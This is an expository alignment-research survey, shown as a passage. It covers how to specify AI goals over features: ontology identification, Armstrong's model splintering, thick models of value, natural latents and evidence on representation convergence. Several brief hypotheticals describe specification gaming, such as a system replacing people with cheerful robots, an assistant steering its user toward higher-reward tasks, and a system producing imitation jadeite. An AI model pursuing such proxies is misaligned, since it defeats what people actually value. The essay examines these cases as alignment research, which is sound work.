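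*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) developed this idea for machine learning. People compared two examples and also indicated which features they preferred. With both kinds of answer, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than it needed with choices alone. The researchers also tested it with people in a mushroom-foraging task. "Pragmatic" refers to how people interpret one another in conversation. If Ann mentions only the taste, we assume the cup isn't important to her.

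That assumption is risky for someone like Cleo. If we ask why she chose the coffee, she will probably mention the taste and leave out the red cup, because she chose the coffee in spite of it. We would then wrongly predict that she doesn't mind which colour she gets. It would be safer to ask about each feature separately, including those that counted against her choice, although how a questionnaire divides features can change the weights people report.

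Dietrich and List suggest that people may know which properties they care about in a context better than they know what made them care. If so, William could tell us that he wants the big banana for its size, but not that the smell of chocolate made him forget his manners. His answer would correctly explain his choice, but it would be a poor guide to what he would want without the smell of chocolate.

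Researchers can also look for features in choices that people have already made. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break data down into a limited number of active features, to study seven datasets in which people chose between answers from language models. A small number of interpretable features accounted for most of what opaque models could predict about the choices. The features people preferred differed between datasets. For example, Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators in some other datasets disliked them. Users of one public comparison site tended to vote against refusals, a preference that developers may not want a model to extend to dangerous requests.

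The method also checks which preferences can be measured from a dataset. If the two answers in each pair never differ in politeness, for example, no number of votes can show whether people care about it. This is useful to check before collecting more data. But a feature that predicts choices need not be the reason for them. If longer answers are usually more thorough, an apparent preference for length may be a preference for thoroughness. Similarly, "in a red cup" would predict Ann's orders perfectly even if the cup were not her reason for ordering.

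Feature-level data therefore help most when the relevant properties are already on the list and people can tell them apart. Ann may be sure that she comes to the café for the coffee and not the cup. But if the café has never served decaf, she has always had the taste and the caffeine together, and she may not know which she would miss.

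## Proposals to define an AI system's goals over features

Ann could find out what she would miss by ordering a decaf, because taste and caffeine are both properties she can name. The designers of an AI system, however, may have to define its goal before anyone knows which properties the system will later use to describe the world. Some researchers still hope to define the goal over features, and to give the system a way to translate the goal when its description of the world changes. Others think features are too simple to represent what people value.

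### A system told to make diamond

The standard example is a machine that makes diamond. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to specify a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it seems to have a precise physical definition, as carbon in which each atom bonds to four others.

The designers still have to connect this definition to the system's model of the world. *Ontology identification* supposes that the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The model gives each atom a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and the goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. If the system then discovers nuclear physics and adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, nothing in the new model has type 6, so the system has nothing to count.

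We would want the system to conclude that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and keep making diamond. The article calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it, although de Blanc's translation method is arguably one. According to the article, the problem will probably also arise long before a system discovers new physics. A practical system would use a model of wings to design an aircraft and a model of atoms to do chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamond without learning anything new about diamond.

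Besides a definition of diamond, a feature-based goal would therefore need a system that builds its models in a language whose categories the designers can read. This rules out the arbitrary programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses. The designers would also need a rule for finding the right category again whenever the model changes.

One possible rule picks out things made of six X's, six Y's and six Z's that share X's with four similar things. If these are electrons, protons and neutrons, the rule picks out ordinary carbon. But it excludes carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron and makes up about 1% of the carbon in natural diamond. Another rule picks out whatever causes pictures of diamonds, which could be a glass copy. The system could also ask its programmers, but its definition of a programmer is written in the old vocabulary too. If it defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms,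 it may no longer be able to find any.

Some of these choices depend on what the designers want. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and physics doesn't determine whether it should count. The article compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities we value in people and lack others.

The forum discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* concerns systems that would use a limited set of human answers to factual questions to learn how to translate between models. One participant asks where a system would get information about our values if the right translation depends on them. Another suggests that the information comes from assuming that a true boundary exists between diamond and everything else. But if that boundary covers every possible case, the assumption already includes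 an answer to whether carbon-14 counts as diamond. A system could instead leave ambiguous cases undecided, which seems more honest but means that it would decide fewer cases.

Pärnpuu (2016) argues in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that the ontology identification problem is really several problems, which need different solutions. A goal about carbon may be fairly easy to translate into nuclear physics, which describes carbon in more detail. In other cases, the concepts of the old and new models may not correspond at all. A goal can also turn out to be about something that doesn't exist, as when a system has to find someone's sister and learns that there is no sister. Pärnpuu's human example is a Christian who loses her faith. She may still want to help the poor, but she needs a new reason to do so.

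### Carrying a goal to a better model

Stuart Armstrong proposes to study the change from one model to the next directly, without first defining diamond or happiness for every possible world. He calls the problem model splintering. The *technical model refinement formalism* represents a model as

$$M=\{F,E,Q\},$$

where $F$ is a set of features, $E$ is the set of environments in which the model applies, and $Q$ is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. In the ideal gas model, for example, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. The environments are ordinary conditions, and $Q$ follows the ideal gas law.

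A better model might add the volume that the gas's own molecules take up. It can then distinguish nitrogen from oxygen, which the old model treated alike. Armstrong calls a new model $M^*$ a refinement if it is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy, and a map $q$ takes some of its environments onto all of the old ones. Here, $q$ simply forgets the volume of the molecules. If $R$ is the old reward, a new reward $R^*$ is a "refactoring" of it when

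$$R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*))$$

for every new environment $e^*$ that $q$ maps to an old one. This is de Blanc's formula for the case where each new state corresponds to exactly one old state. But the new model may also include environments with no old counterpart, and there the equation leaves the reward open.

Armstrong's main example is a factory that sorts two kinds of object. One kind is red, smooth, cubic and dark, and the other is blue, furred, egg-shaped and glowing. The old reward counts red objects. If the system's new model includes all four features, any reward of the form

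$$R^*=\alpha R_{\text{red}}+\beta R_{\text{smooth}}+\gamma R_{\text{cube}}+\delta R_{\text{dark}},\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta=1,$$

agrees with the old one on every object the factory has handled. A glowing, furred, red egg is worth $\alpha$, which could be any number. Ann's and Ben's orders left their values open in the same way, because taste and colour always came together.

To narrow the choice, Armstrong considers only "natural" refactorings, which approximately match the old reward and can be defined simply in terms of that reward and the new features. This excludes a reward that counts every red object except one, which he compares to Goodman's "grue". If two natural refactorings still disagree substantially, the goal has splintered. New features do not always splinter a goal. If the system learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, but every cube is one or the other and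 no egg is either, it can keep its old behaviour by counting both colours.

The order in which the system notices features can hide the problem. Suppose it notices only colour in the factory, then enters a world where colour and shape vary independently. Its only natural continuation is to count red objects, and it will still do so if it later notices shape. But a system that notices both from the start would find two natural continuations, counting red objects and counting cubes. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the one used in training, rather than with the latest revision.

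### What to do when a goal splinters

A system that detects splintering can ask people what they meant, or act more cautiously. One cautious rule, from earlier work on inverse reward design, ranks each option by the lowest score that any candidate reward gives it. If the system can't tell whether to collect red things or cubes, this rule ranks a red cube above a red egg or a blue cube. If only the red egg and the blue cube are available, the rule ties them, because both have a lowest score of 0.

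Asking questions won't always settle the matter either. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves underdefined. For example, if Homer had programmed a machine to increase people's honour, it would by now have had to choose between reputation, chastity, integrity and vengeance, among other things. Armstrong expects happiness to split into separate things similarly, and thinks we will then choose, rather than discover, which of them to call "happiness". The jade collector is in the same position if she finds that nothing she cared about before decides between the two minerals.

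Another safeguard deals with properties that never varied in training. A system that learned to tell happy people from sad ones might replace everyone with cheerful robots, since both groups were human. Armstrong suggests penalising environments that were improbable under the old model, using $\log Q(e)$. In one version he multiplies the penalty by the gap between the old reward and its maximum. This seems to be a mistake, because robots cheerful enough to earn the maximum reward would incur no penalty.

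Armstrong recognises that even a corrected penalty would be too strict. The date is a feature, so the system would incur a penalty for anything it did after training ended. The system would also treat people unlike those in the training data as improbable. He proposes letting some features vary freely, but someone would then have to decide which ones.

Commenters have raised other difficulties with Armstrong's proposal. If the factory manager keeps one object of each kind in a display case for visitors, the natural extension of the goal would have the robot sort these two with the rest. The manager wants an extension that exempts them, but the appeal to naturalness was meant to exclude rewards that make exceptions for particular objects.

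Another commenter thought that Armstrong had combined two different problems, unfamiliar inputs and changes of model. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may call a white cat a dog, even though the features it uses haven't changed. Armstrong replied that methods for dealing with either problem may also help with the other. The commenter agreed that the remedies may be similar once something has gone wrong, but pointed out that preventing the two problems requires different measures. The commenter also favoured defining rewards only over sensor readings and commands to the machine's moving parts, because a refined model can leave these unchanged. This proposal has the drawback that de Blanc saw in goals defined over percepts.

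Armstrong's company tested concept extrapolation, his method for handling splintering, on CoinRun and got better results than with standard training. This is a real case of splintering, because reaching the coin and going right were a single goal in training and later became two. But the agent received the same kind of images throughout, so the experiment didn't test a change like the one from atoms to nuclei, where the map $q$ is itself hard to find.

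Armstrong's method handles new items well when their features are familiar. When a property is new or splits, the method can flag that the goal has become ambiguous, but only if the new model contains the features that distinguish the possible meanings. Lancaster's and Dietrich and List's models also depend on a stock of features in this way. The similarity is only structural, since Armstrong builds on machine learning and Goodman's puzzle, not on their models.

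### Values that are hard to treat as features

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises a more basic assumption, that an AI system should be aligned with people's preferences. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and that we need to know someone's reasons to predict how she would extend a preference to an unfamiliar option in a way she would endorse.

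This is very close to Dietrich and List's starting point, but again the likeness is structural. In setting out this view, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite psychologists who study how people construct preferences, and philosophers such as Joseph Raz, Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang, but not Dietrich and List. They draw more directly on neighbouring work. For preferences with gaps, they recommend ceteris paribus networks, among other tools. They also discuss the rule that AI researchers most often use to infer preferences from choices,

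$$P(c)\propto\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]),$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably a person picks the better option. This has the same form as the logit model that McFadden and Train used for commuters. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, it satisfies independence from irrelevant alternatives, so it can make the red bus mistake too.

An obvious way to include values is to treat "helpful" and "beautiful" as features and define a utility function over them. They see much merit in this, but think it oversimplifies what the words mean. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with everything already known in the field, and judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do. Dietrich and List's relational properties can record the result of such a judgement, since they depend on the context as well as the option. But the model takes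 that result as given, whereas an AI system would have to work it out.

Using a utility function also means assuming that people can always weigh their values against one another. Suppose someone can stay in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better. This is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a small pay rise in one of the countries would settle the choice, but here it might leave her just as undecided. Dietrich and List's preference orders are complete, so they can represent her as indifferent but not as unable to compare the two options.

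Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions with three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each relevant value. She then tries to weigh these evaluations against one another. This weighing can depend on the context and may leave some options unranked. Finally, she chooses using whatever ranking results. The first stage resembles a motivational state, and the second resembles a weighing relation. But Dietrich and List's weighing relation stays the same across contexts, which makes it useful for predicting new choices. If the weighing can change with the context, we learn less about new choices from old ones.

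There is also a danger that a system whose goals vary with the context will try to influence which contexts arise. Suppose an assistant can score up to 10 for writing an email and up to 4 for checking a contract, and tries to maximise its total. It has an incentive to steer its user towards emails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system no preference between outcomes that involve different sequences of contexts, while keeping its preferences complete within each sequence. They add that it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

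Their approach can handle new items as long as the system can evaluate them, and it may handle some new properties too. A procedure that estimates effects on health could respond to a toxic jacket coating, even if nobody had listed coatings as a feature. The system is therefore less limited by its set of features, but it still has to learn the right procedures. The paper suggests that language models could supply approximate meanings for words like "helpful" within a more structured model of how people reason. It describes the language models of 2024 as too unreliable to serve as models of people by themselves.

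It is harder to handle changes in which properties a person cares about. A system could ask what she would want if she were better informed, which helps when her preferences change because she learns facts. But when her values themselves change, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. They propose that the system then follow standards for how a good assistant should behave. An assistant to the jade collector, for example, might check with her before buying any jadeite. This policy is sensible, but it doesn't determine whether she values the mineral.

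### Values as ways of paying attention

Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote a broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which calls for "thick models of value". These would represent why people value things and how their values fit together. The co-authors argue that neither preference orders nor written instructions do this. For example, the instruction "be helpful" doesn't contain the reasoning an assistant needs to choose among giving a student the answers to a take-home exam, refusing, and explaining the ideas without the answers.

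One version of the proposal describes a value as a policy of attention. When people make a choice that matters to them, they look for certain things in the options, and those things count as values if they are more than means to something else. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed this idea in an earlier study that used a language model to interview Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests. One request came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to, because of the Bible. When they reflected on what they were looking for in a response, they mentioned things like chances for her to consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

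Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in a particular situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" and used it to find the values that the group considered wisest. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is an encouraging sign that the procedure is legitimate. But the study didn't test whether a system that followed the winning values would handle unfamiliar cases as participants wanted, and the people who ran it also helped write the new proposal.

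A policy of attention closely resembles a motivational state, but Dietrich and List allow any property to become salient, for whatever psychological reason. The interviews instead try to find what people want to attend to after reflection. If William still wanted to be polite on reflection, his choice of the banana when he smells chocolate would be poor evidence of his values. Asking what he wants on reflection helps with fidelity because it offers a way to choose between his two patterns of behaviour.

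Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences can't easily record that someone values honesty because it enables trust. This is true of a plain ranking, which is how they define the approach they criticise. Dietrich and List's model does include motivating reasons, but Schwarz pointed out that it leaves out facts that connect one thing to another. "Honesty enables trust" is such a fact. Edelman and colleagues say that work by Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, and by Itai Sher, goes furthest towards combining preferences with thicker models. That work is also about reasons, so by citing it they do acknowledge a link with theories of choice.

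They also point out that any method of learning values has to choose which questions to ask, since there are endless possible comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, or ask whether she would keep a promise under pressure. The researcher needs some idea of what integrity is to know that these are the right questions. This supports the view that choices alone won't supply the list of properties.

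A system would judge a new item by the criteria that people already use, but a new property would probably require another interview. The proposal is more useful when a familiar value turns out to combine several values, or conflicts with another. If a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant could ask whether she cares about vitality and enjoying exercise or about improving her test results. When honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person might explain when each should take priority. Edelman and colleagues would count this more comprehensive value as an improvement, so a system could distinguish it from an arbitrary change. But this works only if people recognise such a value when they reflect, and a jade collector who can't say whether she loved the stone's beauty or its history may not find one.

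The approach doesn't need a fixed list of features, because people can describe a criterion in any words. But a system then has to interpret those words, and a language model could apply "chances to consult trusted mentors" as inconsistently as "be helpful". The more specific wording should reduce this problem, and the moral graph adds information about which criterion to use in which situation. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They leave open whether values elicited in this way can reliably guide an AI system's behaviour in ways users would endorse.

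## Whether different models of the world share features

Any system with a goal defined over features has to find those features in its own model of the world. To apply a criterion like "chances to consult trusted mentors", for example, it has to find mentors and trust. If the system adopts a new model, that model must contain the valued features or something from which the system can work them out. Carbon can be worked out from nuclear physics, but relativity has no absolute simultaneity, which the two sisters wanted when they planned to open their letters at exactly the same moment.

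There is some evidence that AI models with different training come to resemble one another. They may be similar overall, meaning that they treat the same things as alike. It may also be possible to translate a particular feature, such as "carbon", from one model into another. If someone values that feature, the translation may or may not match what she meant. Most of the experiments measure overall similarity, but a feature-based goal depends on whether the feature can be translated and whether the translation matches what she meant.

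### Valuing things that nobody observes

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explains the difficulty in his essay *The Pointers Problem*. A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers rather than observes directly. Most of what people care about is latent, since their eyes receive light and their brains infer trees, cars and other people's happiness. Wentworth represents a person as an expected utility maximiser whose utility function depends mainly on latent variables. For example, the agent wants a stranger to be happy, not just to look happy, even if she will never find out whether the stranger is.

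Suppose an AI system tries to learn a person's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. She ranks a world low only when she notices a mass grave on the news, so the system may learn that she wants killings kept out of the news. It has learned what affects her estimate of how good a world is, but she cares about the world itself. Asking her to rank the system's actions instead doesn't help much, because she can't foresee all their effects, and some may not fit her model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a premodern person's.

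If the system adopts a person's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but the variables she values may not be defined in its own model. For example, someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants them to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but an accurate model contains no ghosts for the system to make happy. The pointers problem is the problem of specifying what, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" means.

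Wentworth is more hopeful that different models would share the concept of a tree. Trees follow a pattern that occurs in many places, so examining one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this pattern, because it helps any observer make predictions.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn this thought into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as measurements of two distant parts of the world. Their models predict the same distribution of observations but may use different latent variables. Whether Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses, depends on two conditions.

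- **Mediation.** Once we know $\Lambda$, the observables are independent. $\Lambda$ therefore accounts for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common.
- **Redundancy.** Each observable determines $\Lambda$ by itself, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. Anyone can estimate it very precisely from either of two small regions some distance apart, and given the temperature, the detailed states of those regions are roughly independent.

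**Theorem.** If $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over them, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

The proof for the exact case uses the fact that the observables are independent given $\Lambda$. This makes $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ independent given $\Lambda$ too. Both equal $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda$. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so $\Lambda'$ can take only one value given $\Lambda$.

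Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the number of bits of information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once we know $\Lambda$. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, also in bits, that can remain on average after we see just one of the observables. Then the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once we know $\Lambda$ satisfies

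$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Suppose Alice and Bob predict the same distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent variable that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is also redundant, which makes it a natural latent. The "if" part is the theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent variable, since either trivially mediates. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each observable alone must determine her variable.

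This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose goal was to keep a region at a certain temperature. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about two parts of the gas and explains why they are related, the model must contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if nothing in it is labelled "atom".

### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a bag holds two types of coin in equal numbers. One type lands heads with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. Someone draws a coin and flips it 20 times, then another 20 times. Alice's latent variable is the type of coin, and the two batches of flips are $X_1$ and $X_2$.

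The flips are independent given the type, so $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}=0$. Each batch also nearly determines the type. Guessing from the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.032 bits, where complete ignorance would be 1 bit. Suppose Bob has never heard of the two types and describes the coin by its centre of mass. If his description fully explains why the batches resemble each other, it determines the type to within $2\times0.032=0.064$ bits.

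Wentworth and Lorell's example uses two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The median of a batch is its majority result. The second batch determines the first batch's median to within 0.058 bits, and the theorem implies that the coin's bias determines it to within about 0.12 bits.

The median isn't a natural latent, however. By a rough calculation, the two batches share 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit of that. Alice can still translate the median into Bob's terms, because the theorem requires only that her variable be redundant and that his be a mediator. Someone who wants to carry a value over to another model can therefore focus on whether the valued variable is redundant.

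Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as approximately a natural latent, but no finite batch determines a bias exactly, so we have to round it. If we sort a coin's bias into ten equal ranges, a batch of 1,000 flips leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the range, and two batches still share about 1 bit that the range doesn't explain. With a hundred ranges, the range explains almost everything the batches share, but a batch leaves about 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the range. Narrower ranges therefore improve mediation but weaken redundancy. The bag of coins avoids this conflict because it contains only two types of coin.

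### What the theorem does not guarantee

Much of what people value probably isn't a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell don't claim that all of it is. Suppose two mints made the coins in the bag, each producing equal numbers of both types, and Alice wants the coin to come from the older mint. Flipping the coin will never reveal which mint made it. Bob can explain every flip without mentioning mints, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that his model contains what Alice wants. A stranger's cheerful temperament may well be redundant, because it shows in many separate encounters. But people can also care about what the stranger felt during one afternoon alone, which may have left hardly any trace.

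Even when every relevant property is a natural latent, the theorem doesn't determine which one a person values. Two chips from the same stone will usually give the same evidence about whether the stone looks like jade and whether it is nephrite. Both properties may therefore translate well into another model, but the collector still has to decide which one she values.

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on the observables, which also limits its use after a scientific discovery, since people often adopt a new model because the old one made bad predictions. The theorem can still apply to whatever both models predict correctly. For instance, classical and quantum physics make nearly the same predictions for the temperature of a warm room. But the error terms cover only imperfect mediation and imperfect redundancy, so we can't use them to judge how well a translation will work when the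 two models' predictions differ slightly.

Finally, a model can contain the information about a feature without any part that looks like the feature. If Bob remembers the first 20 flips, they nearly determine the type of coin, but someone has to count the heads to find it. Counting is easy, whereas in a large neural network, finding the right function could be most of the work of identifying the feature. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to discover which words refer to which natural latents.

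They also argue that systems with limited capacity will often use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between its observables. They present this as an intuition, not a theorem. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 essay by someone studying this work, says the literature has too few precise examples and ties the mathematics to them too loosely. The die example supports this criticism, since the conflict between its two conditions appears only when one works out the numbers.

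### Do models become more alike?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks converge on similar representations. A network represents an input, such as a picture or sentence, as a long list of numbers, or a point in space. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between inputs in one model increasingly resemble those in another. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality.

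If different models of the world share features, translating between them might be straightforward. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states this hypothesis formally by assuming an underlying space from which a different process generates each kind of data, such as images or text. A model that reversed the process that generated its data would recover the underlying space, and we could translate between any two such models through that space.

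In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the reported convergence came from the way researchers had measured it. Larger models represent inputs with longer lists of numbers, and some common measures give long lists a high similarity score even when the lists are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which tends to rise with the number of pairs compared.

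To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that texts no longer matched their images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to see what scores chance would produce, and counted only similarity above a high percentile of those scores. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts.

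The correction reduced the correlation between a standard measure of global similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a second global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But a local measure, based on whether an input has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models, kept a correlation of about 0.85. As capability rose, the models increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. These correlations show how closely similarity follows capability, not how similar the models are, and the language models came from families that are now several years old. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also links performance to similarity only when similarity is measured by nearest neighbours, and notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

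Two models that always agree about neighbours can't each be using a different vocabulary from the weather example, because a hot, rainy, windy day has partly different neighbours in the two vocabularies. But agreement about neighbours doesn't determine which features the models use. For example, we can plot foods by their energy and protein, or turn the axes by 45 degrees and plot them by the sum and difference of the two. Turning the axes leaves every distance, and therefore every neighbour, the same. Only the first description has an axis for protein, although anyone who knows how the axes were turned can recover protein from the second.

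Some critics accept that models share structure but doubt that it reveals a shared reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations can't settle what a representation is about, a difficulty philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose two models each have an internal state that responds to both jadeite and nephrite. The state might represent jade, tough green stone, or "jadeite or anything easily mistaken for it". Even if the two states always occur together, we still don't know which of these they represent. This ambiguity matters more for goals than for most other uses of a model, because a system meant to pursue jadeite may instead produce many convincing imitations.

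### Translating between text models

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, directly tested translation between models that turn texts into embeddings. They assumed that they had embeddings from two models but no text that both had processed. This is like learning to translate between two languages from two separate libraries, without a dictionary.

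Their method, vec2vec, learns to map both sets of embeddings into a shared space and out again. In training, it tries to make translated embeddings indistinguishable from real ones, to recover the original after a round trip, and to preserve the relationships between embeddings. De Blanc's two maps between old and new states had a similar aim. Each training set came from a million short passages. To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the closest of up to 8,192 real embeddings was the one for the same text. The table gives the share of texts for which it was, for the worst and best pairs of models. (Two models have the same backbone if they were built from the same kind of base network.)

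| Test | Worst pair | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Passages like those in training | 82% | 100% |
| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53% | 100% |
| Medical records, same backbone | 46% | 100% |
| Medical records, different backbones | 1% | 60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0% | 72% |

The first row is remarkable because untranslated embeddings from models with different backbones did no better than chance. Even 1% is far above the chance rate of about 0.01%. But the results are much worse on unfamiliar material, and a goal would have to survive that kind of change. The translation is also hard to find. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues chose the best of several runs, and in one pair of models, removing any one of three main parts of the method reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

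Jha and colleagues also tested whether translated medical records kept their meaning. For each record, they looked for the ten closest disease descriptions and checked whether at least one was correct. When records were translated between models with different backbones, at least one description was correct for 9% to 36% of records. When one model embedded both the records and the descriptions, the figure was 76% to 100%. They emphasise that the translations preserve concepts like "alveolar periostitis" that never appeared in training. The translations carry some medical information, but someone who valued treating a particular disease would lose track of many patients who have it.

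### One network, several lists of features

The strongest evidence against a single shared list of features comes from comparing different analyses of the same network. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's internal state $x$ by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a candidate feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how active it is. Training rewards accurate approximations and penalises using many features at once. Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a dictionary is canonical, by which they mean unique, complete and made of features that don't divide further.

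Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Earlier work had shown that features split as dictionaries grow. In one study, a single feature for text in an encoding called base64 became three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also contain features with no counterpart in smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding unmatched features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its approximations, so it had been missing information.

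Other features in large dictionaries were combinations of simpler parts. The researchers trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the 49,152 directions in one dictionary from such parts. It used about four parts per feature and accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

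The penalty on using many features at once helps to explain this. Suppose a network represents objects with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square, "blue" and "square", whereas a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty therefore favours the combinations, even if colour and shape are independent in the network.

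The choice of dictionary affects any goal that refers to these features. Suppose a designer wants a system to value blue things. In the small dictionary, she gives "blue" a weight of 1. The large dictionary has no "blue" feature, so she has to give the same weight to "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle". If she translates "blue" as the single closest feature, the system may value only blue squares. Both dictionaries describe the nine familiar objects perfectly well, but only the small one gives her an obvious way to extend the goal to a new shape such as a star, because "blue" still applies to a blue star and none of the nine combinations does.

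All eight dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network, so they start from identical representations. Convergence between networks therefore can't by itself produce a unique list of features. Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small language models and no very large dictionaries, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical features exist. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which is reasonable for a researcher studying a model but less satisfactory for defining a goal for situations that nobody has foreseen.

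### Attaching a goal to a translated feature

A system could have an accurate feature for human happiness and use it only to predict what people will do. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes this point about systems that merely track "quoted human concepts". To pursue what people value, a system must connect its own goals to the same structure that people's concepts pick out, which a correct translation makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

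A goal also requires more of a feature than prediction does. A feature that responds to happy faces may predict happiness well in ordinary photographs, where nearly everyone who looks happy is happy. But a system that tries to increase the feature's activity has a reason to look for exceptions, such as Armstrong's cheerful robots. Jha and colleagues' accuracy scores couldn't reveal this problem, because they measure how well translation works on existing texts, not on situations a system has created in pursuit of a goal.

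Experiments that change a network's features are closer to what a goal would require. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) measured which features respond to which known concepts, then altered the features to see what else changed. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Altering one feature often affected many concepts, even under idealised conditions. A designer who found a feature that responded only to happiness would still need to check what else changed when the system acted on it.
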